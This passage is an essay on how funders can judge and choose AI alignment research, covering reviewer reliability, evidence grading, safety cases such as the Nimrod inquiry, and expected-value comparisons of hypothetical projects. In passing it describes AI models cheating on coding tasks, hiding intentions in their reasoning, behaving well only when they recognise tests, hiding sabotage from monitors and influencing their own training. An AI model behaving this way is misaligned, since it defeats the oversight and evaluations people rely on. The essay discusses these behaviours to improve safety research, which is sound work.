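Critics also complain that funders estimate a grant's value in detail beforehand but seldom check it afterwards. Grantmakers who never find out what happened can't learn from their mistakes. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, is a partial exception. Its staff often attach numerical predictions to their grants. In 2022 it reported that several hundred of these had come due and that they were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events the staff considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. These predictions mostly concern milestones, such as whether a group will hire someone or publish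 a paper.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed earlier attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. It found that researchers usually couldn't compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, and that forecasters often had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. Open Philanthropy plans to keep making long-range forecasts about its own work so that it can eventually learn whether they are accurate.

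Outsiders can do some checking too. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere looked up the results of about two dozen grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. He judged about half of them at least as successful as hoped, and found too little information to judge about a quarter. This was one person's opinion, and a project can do everything it promised without reducing any risk. A more informative test would be to give a new panel a mix of finished projects and applications that the funder narrowly rejected, without revealing which were which, and then see what the rejected applicants went on to do. If they did just as well, the funder's choices among close candidates added little.

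### When reviewers disagree

Machine learning researchers have measured how consistent their own reviewers are. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, and the other rejected about half of those. If both had chosen the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39% of the 166.

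The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts and found no relationship among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect proxy for quality, but the result suggests that a funder should trust reviewers more to remove weak proposals than to rank strong ones. Averaging several independent reviews also helps, as it did for the forecasters in the tournament, because individual errors partly cancel.

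Reviewers can also agree for bad reasons. In a 2022 study, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same paper to more than 500 reviewers. Only 23% of those who saw just the name of its Nobel laureate author recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw just the name of his little-known co-author. NeurIPS reviewers don't see authors' names, but grantmakers almost always know who is applying.

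Some alignment researchers worry that "good research" in their field has come to mean whatever a few prominent people approve of. A young researcher who needs those people's support does well by predicting what they will like, which is an informal version of reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues chose a panel with a record of accuracy and kept the two groups apart. Prominent alignment researchers have no comparable record of identifying work that prevents catastrophes, and they read each other's opinions. They may still be the best judges available, and following them is often sensible for a funder with little technical knowledge.

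A funder can reduce the problem by collecting written reviews before the reviewers talk to each other. It can also ask each reviewer to predict how the others will rate a project. A reviewer may strongly support a project while correctly predicting that nearly everyone else will dislike it. She at least understands the prevailing opinion and has deliberately rejected it, so her reasons deserve a closer look than her effect on the average score would suggest.

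## Combining the evidence and choosing which alignment research to support

A funder may have benchmark scores, incident reports, audit results and several reviewers' opinions about one project, and these often conflict. Doctors who write treatment guidelines routinely combine conflicting evidence, but they usually have trials to start from. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, tried to do the same for public health emergencies, where trials are scarce.

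### How a committee graded quarantine

The National Academies' *Evidence-Based Practice for Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2020) looks at how people in other fields reach conclusions without trials, because researchers cannot randomly assign towns to have an epidemic. When TWA Flight 800 exploded in mid-air, for example, investigators concluded that the explosion had begun inside the plane, partly from the direction in which the metal had bent. Nobody needs a trial of parachutes either, because physicists know how air resistance slows a falling body.

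The committee began with studies that compared what happened with and without a practice. A group of studies that included randomized trials started at a grade of "high," and any other group started at "low." The committee then lowered the grade for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or a setting unlike the one of interest. It occasionally raised the grade for a very large effect.

Next it considered all the other evidence, including mechanisms established in other sciences, computer models, interviews, case reports and after-action reports, in which agencies describe what went well and badly in an emergency or exercise. Case reports alone could not raise a grade. Very supportive evidence from a mechanism or models could raise it by one level, and a combination of mechanisms, models and interviews could raise it by two.

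Quarantine means separating people who may have caught a disease but aren't ill. The committee found three studies of whether quarantine reduces transmission, and the National Academies describe them in an appendix.

- During the 2009–10 flu pandemic, a Japanese car factory told sick workers to stay home with pay and asked workers with sick relatives at home to do the same. Its workers were about 20% less likely to catch the flu than those at another factory.
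- During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, quarantine prevented about one case for every 7.5 exposed people who were quarantined.
- During a 2011 measles epidemic in Geneva, quarantine reduced the risk of transmission by nearly 75%.

All three results favored quarantine, but the studies were weak. The flu study compared only two factories, so any other difference between them could explain the 20%. The Geneva researchers did not adjust for differences between people who quarantined and people who did not. The committee graded the three studies together as "low."

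The committee then raised the grade by two levels, from "low" to "high." The mechanism is simple, since an infected person who meets nobody while contagious can't infect anyone. The committee also examined twelve modeling studies, which suggested that quarantine could bring outbreaks of some diseases under control, including Ebola, but probably not whooping cough. It also found twelve case reports that recorded whether anyone in quarantine became ill. In seven of them someone did, so quarantine may have prevented further infections. The other five, in which nobody became ill, are not evidence either way.

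A grade of "high" seems right for the committee's modest claim that quarantine can reduce transmission "in certain circumstances." But the models and the mechanism are not really separate evidence, because anyone who models quarantine assumes that separated people infect fewer others. The committee warned that the models' assumptions tend to exaggerate the benefit.

The grade also doesn't determine whether officials should use quarantine in the next epidemic. As the National Academies note, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded in 2017 that voluntary home quarantine might be advisable for people exposed to pandemic flu in their household. In 2019, the World Health Organization did not recommend quarantine for pandemic flu. The National Academies committee recommended that officials use quarantine only after considering the disease, the likely harms and whether they can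 carry it out. The harms can be serious. In the Japanese study, workers who stayed home with a sick relative were about twice as likely to catch the flu as workers at the other factory who also had a sick relative.

The committee did not use after-action reports in its grade for quarantine. It used them in two other reviews, but most of the reports scored poorly for rigor, so it treated them mainly as a source of practical experience. It had no formula for combining the evidence and acknowledged that others might grade it differently. Its main safeguard was to publish the reason for every change, so that readers could see where they disagreed.

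A funder of alignment research could follow the same steps, starting with experiments that compare copies of a model trained with and without a method. But the funder could rarely take the step that raised the rating for quarantine to "high," because alignment researchers have nothing like the germ theory of disease to explain why models become misaligned. Most claims about much more capable systems would therefore stay at "low" or "very low," however many experiments on current models supported them.

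The committee also accepted evidence from similar practices outside emergencies, which it called parallel evidence, but warned that the difference in setting can matter. Teaching people about heart disease may change their behavior more than teaching them about disasters, which are less likely to affect them. Funders need the same caution when they apply evidence from counterterrorism or nuclear power to AI.

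### Ten papers that share an assumption

Counting the mechanism and the models separately did little harm with quarantine, because germ theory is true. The theories behind alignment research are much less certain, so the same mistake could be disastrous there. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that it could make people far too confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

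In a hypothetical case, AI agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

The effect can be large. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is safe, and ten papers each report a good result. Each result has a probability of 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 2. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰).

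Now suppose all ten papers rely on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has a 0.8 probability of a good result whether or not the model is safe, so the results reveal nothing. The odds are then

0.8¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 5

The top line is the probability of ten good results if the model is safe. The bottom line is the same probability if the model is unsafe, summed over two cases: the assumption is true and the model passes ten sound tests by luck, or the assumption is false and the tests are worthless. The probability that the model is unsafe is now about 17%, compared with 0.1% if the papers were independent.

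This comparison is slightly unfair, because the independent papers had no assumption that could fail. In the next table, every assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and only the number of papers that share it changes.

| What the ten papers rely on | Odds that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Ten separate assumptions, one for each paper | 165 to 1 |
| Two separate assumptions, with five papers relying on each | 20 to 1 |
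| One assumption | 5 to 1 |

Ten more papers of the same kind, all with good results, would raise the odds only from 4.98 to 5.00. If the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the odds can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. If researchers had first tested the assumption and reduced that chance to 5%, the same ten papers would have given odds of about 20 to 1. The agreement between the papers should also make the evaluator more suspicious of the assumption, because an unsafe model would hardly ever pass ten sound tests. Ten good results raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%.

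Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-written research will make this problem worse. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare. Readers can easily see that two papers used the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, but it is much harder to notice that both rest on the same unstated assumption. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at once.

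An evaluator could avoid much of the complexity by relying on a few key papers, but she would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which diagram how the probability of one claim depends on the probability of others. These help only with assumptions that somebody has noticed.

Their argument is logically convincing, but nobody has measured how strongly errors in alignment papers are correlated. The 20% is only an example, and the true figure for a particular group of papers could be much lower or higher. A funder should ask what assumptions a new paper relies on as well as how careful the work is. A slightly messy experiment that relies on a different assumption can be worth more than an excellent experiment that relies on the same assumption as earlier work.

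### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is one way to write down such assumptions. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use and breaks this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, for example that a model will not attempt sabotage, or that a monitor would catch it if it did. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree so that readers can see which claims depend on the same evidence.

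A safety case can declare a system safe when it is not, with fatal results. The manufacturers of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, had recently completed a safety case that declared it safe when Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refueling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Nimrod's safety case left 40% of the risks open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He also recalls that no engineers or crew at the Nimrod's base had helped to write it, very few knew it existed, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than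 £400,000, according to a passage from his report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the work therefore became essentially a "tick-box" exercise. The flight record was also less reassuring than it seemed, because the fleet had a history of fuel leaks that no longer alarmed anyone.

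Haddon-Cave found that safety cases across the military were often long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process of writing a safety case rather than whether its argument was sound. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases," to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted them to be short, and wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role in writing them. He also warned that a complicated diagram can make a weak argument look convincing.

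AI developers risk making the same mistake. If earlier models have caused no disaster, the people writing the safety case may assume that the next one is safe and look for evidence to support that conclusion. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator or the armed forces, not the manufacturer, to control the safety case. An AI developer that writes its own safety case is both the manufacturer and the main operator. Its engineers should help write the case because they know the model best, but somebody with no stake in the release should try to refute it.

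A good safety case also helps a funder, because it shows which claims most need better evidence. Suppose a developer's safety case relies on a monitor that researchers have tested only on models that sabotage work openly. Testing the monitor on models trained to hide their sabotage could make the whole case much stronger or show that it fails, while another test on open sabotage would add little.

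### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The evidence a funder can expect depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can judge it.

**Number-go-up** research aims to improve a clear measurement. An example is a training method that reduces how often a model cheats on coding tasks.

**Normal science** also relies on experiments, but researchers have to interpret the results, predict what else should be true and test those predictions. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned in other ways. In another, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it kept cheating but learned to hide it.

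When people have to judge **conceptual research**, they can't check it by experiment or mathematical proof, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about alignment and the first proposals to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other.

Research can take deep thought without being conceptual in this sense. Relativity took a great deal of thought, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also move from one category to another. The idea that a model might deceive its developers during training began as theory, and researchers can now test parts of it.

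Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at judging normal science, because experiments and proofs expose mistakes. People have a much weaker record in philosophy, politics and long-range predictions, where experts can disagree for decades. He still expects conceptual research to be necessary for building safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even a safety case is partly conceptual, since no experiment shows how to combine many results into one estimate of risk.

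He is cautiously optimistic that researchers can rely mostly on experiments to build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, and that those systems could then help with the conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, because experiments also involve many judgments that are hard to check, such as which behavior to look for and what a result implies about a more capable model. They are right that the boundary between experimental and conceptual work is blurred, but it is still useful because a funder can ask for a disputed experiment to be repeated and often has no equivalent way to check a disputed argument.

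### Comparing three projects

Suppose a funder can afford one of three projects that cost the same.

- The **cheating project** is number-go-up research. Its researchers will develop a training method that reduces cheating on coding tasks. The threat is that a much more capable model cheats in a way that causes a catastrophe.
- The **test-recognition project** is normal science. Its researchers will study how models recognize tests and use the results to design more realistic ones. The threat is that a dangerous model passes its tests by behaving well only when it recognizes them.
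- The **oversight project** is conceptual. Its researchers will try to work out when people can trust AI-written safety research that no human can check. The threat is that developers rely on such research when it is badly wrong.

The value of each project is roughly

chance the threat is real × chance the method works × chance developers adopt it

A threat is "real" here if it would cause a catastrophe unless somebody prevented it. The second probability is conditional on the threat being real, and the third is conditional on the method working. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

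| Project | Threat is real | Method works | Developers adopt it | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 10% | 20% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Test recognition | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Oversight | 40% | 5% | 40% | 0.8% |

The last column also assumes that the catastrophes would be equally bad and that nobody else would do the work. The second assumption is doubtful for the cheating project. Customers dislike models that cheat, so developers are likely to adopt a solution but also likely to pay for one themselves. If there is a 50% chance that they would have found an equally good method without the grant, the grant's value falls from 1.6% to 0.8%.

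Each probability depends on different evidence.

| Question | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Incidents, near misses, experiments that produce a mild form of the behavior, and forecasts | Current models may be unable to cause the harm, and nobody can score the forecasts in time |
| Does the method work? | Copies of a model trained with and without it, held-out proxies, and planted flaws | A more capable model may respond differently |
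| Will developers adopt it? | Its cost, its effect on a model's usefulness, and what developers did with earlier methods | A developer may announce a method but use it on only some of its models |

A benchmark score is therefore evidence about only one of the three probabilities, and usually only about how well the method works on today's models. A high score can't compensate for a low probability that the threat is real.

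Adoption also varies between companies. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade for safety and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades are reviewers' opinions about companies' practices, not measurements of risk, but they give reason to doubt that every developer will adopt a useful method. If the companies that adopt a method account for only half of the danger, the funder should halve the value it assigns to the method.

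The funder should not rely heavily on the ranking in the table, because nobody has good evidence for the 5% chance that the oversight project works. If the true figure is somewhere between 1% and 20%, the project's value is between 0.16% and 3.2%, and it could rank anywhere from last to first among the three. The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. For example, two reviewers who disagree about the oversight project may find that they agree about the threat and disagree only about whether anyone can solve the problem.

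### When a cheap test could change the choice

On these numbers the funder would choose the test-recognition project, but the cheating project is close behind. Before deciding, the funder could pay for a small trial of the cheating project's method on a larger model, using kinds of cheating that the method's inventors had not seen.

Suppose a method that will work on much more capable models has a 90% chance of passing this trial, and any other method has a 30% chance. The cheating project's method has a 20% chance of working, so the chance that it passes is

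0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

If it passes, the probability that it will work rises from 20% to 0.18/0.42, or 43%. The project's value rises to 3.4%, and the funder should choose it. If it fails, its value falls to about 0.3%, and the funder should choose the test-recognition project, which is still worth 2.0%. On average, the chance of preventing a catastrophe becomes

0.42 × 3.4% + 0.58 × 2.0% = 2.6%

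The trial therefore raises the expected value of the grant from 2.0% to 2.6%. If a smaller grant would achieve proportionally less, the trial would be worth up to about a fifth of the money.

A good test for the oversight project is harder to design. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments to see whether AI assistance helps people find them. A funder could adapt this by planting mistakes in a draft of the project's first paper. If reviewers found most of the planted mistakes and no other serious ones, the funder would have more reason to trust the paper's argument.

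Even if this test were as reliable as the trial of the cheating method, it would be worth much less. A pass would raise the oversight project's chance of working from 5% to 14% and its value from 0.8% to 2.2%, barely above the test-recognition project's value. The expected value of the grant would rise by only 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the trial. The test would probably also be less reliable than the trial, since an argument can be free of mistakes without leading to a method that works.

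Sometimes a few conversations with developers are enough to change the funder's choice. If developers said that realistic tests would be too expensive to run before every release, the funder might lower the test-recognition project's chance of adoption from 50% to 30%. The project's value would then be 1.2%, and the cheating project would rank first. Measuring the cheating method's success more precisely on the original tasks would barely help the funder, because no plausible result would change the choice.

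Most funders support many projects, so they should also consider how the projects overlap. Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of working against the same threat. If their chances are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one works. If both depend on the same assumption and work in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is still 20%. A funder making several grants might therefore choose the oversight project over a second project on cheating, even though the oversight project looks worse by itself.

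### Does this favor measurable work?

A critic could object that the procedure is biased against conceptual research. The cheating project can run a trial and improve its score, while the oversight project has to accept whatever score a skeptical funder gives it. That score may be low because evidence is lacking, even if the project has merit. Over time, work that is easy to measure would crowd out the rest, as Wilson warned.

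The objection is largely correct. Some experiments that now look like normal science exist only because somebody worked out the idea before anyone could test it. A funder who insisted on measurable results at the time might have rejected that work. The most important problems may also be ones that current models don't have, and no current experiment can measure those.

The usual reply is that a field can spend money on unmeasured work for years without making progress. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. This example supports both sides, since physicists needed the experiment to show that something was wrong and the theory to give the correct explanation.

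Research on emergency preparedness is a more recent warning. A National Academies committee found that the evidence was still limited after two decades of investment. Of the 1,692 articles in its survey, only about 6% evaluated a specific practice. The committee attributed the limited evidence partly to the difficulty of studying emergencies and partly to fragmented and inconsistent funding.

Too much theory explains only part of this. About 35% of the articles were opinion pieces, conceptual papers or reviews of other work. The other 65% collected and analyzed data systematically, but few of them measured whether a practice worked. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake by producing hundreds of benchmark scores without checking whether the scores predict how later models behave.

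A funder should therefore reserve some money for conceptual research, perhaps a fifth of the budget, and compare those projects mainly with each other. That share is a guess, but any fixed share keeps the projects that are easiest to measure from taking the whole budget. The researchers should still say at the start what progress would look like. They might promise a prediction that someone could test on the next generation of models, a proof, or a list of existing safety arguments that would fail if the researchers are right. If the work produces none of these after several years, and critics who understand it still find it unpersuasive, the funder should give the money to someone with a different idea.
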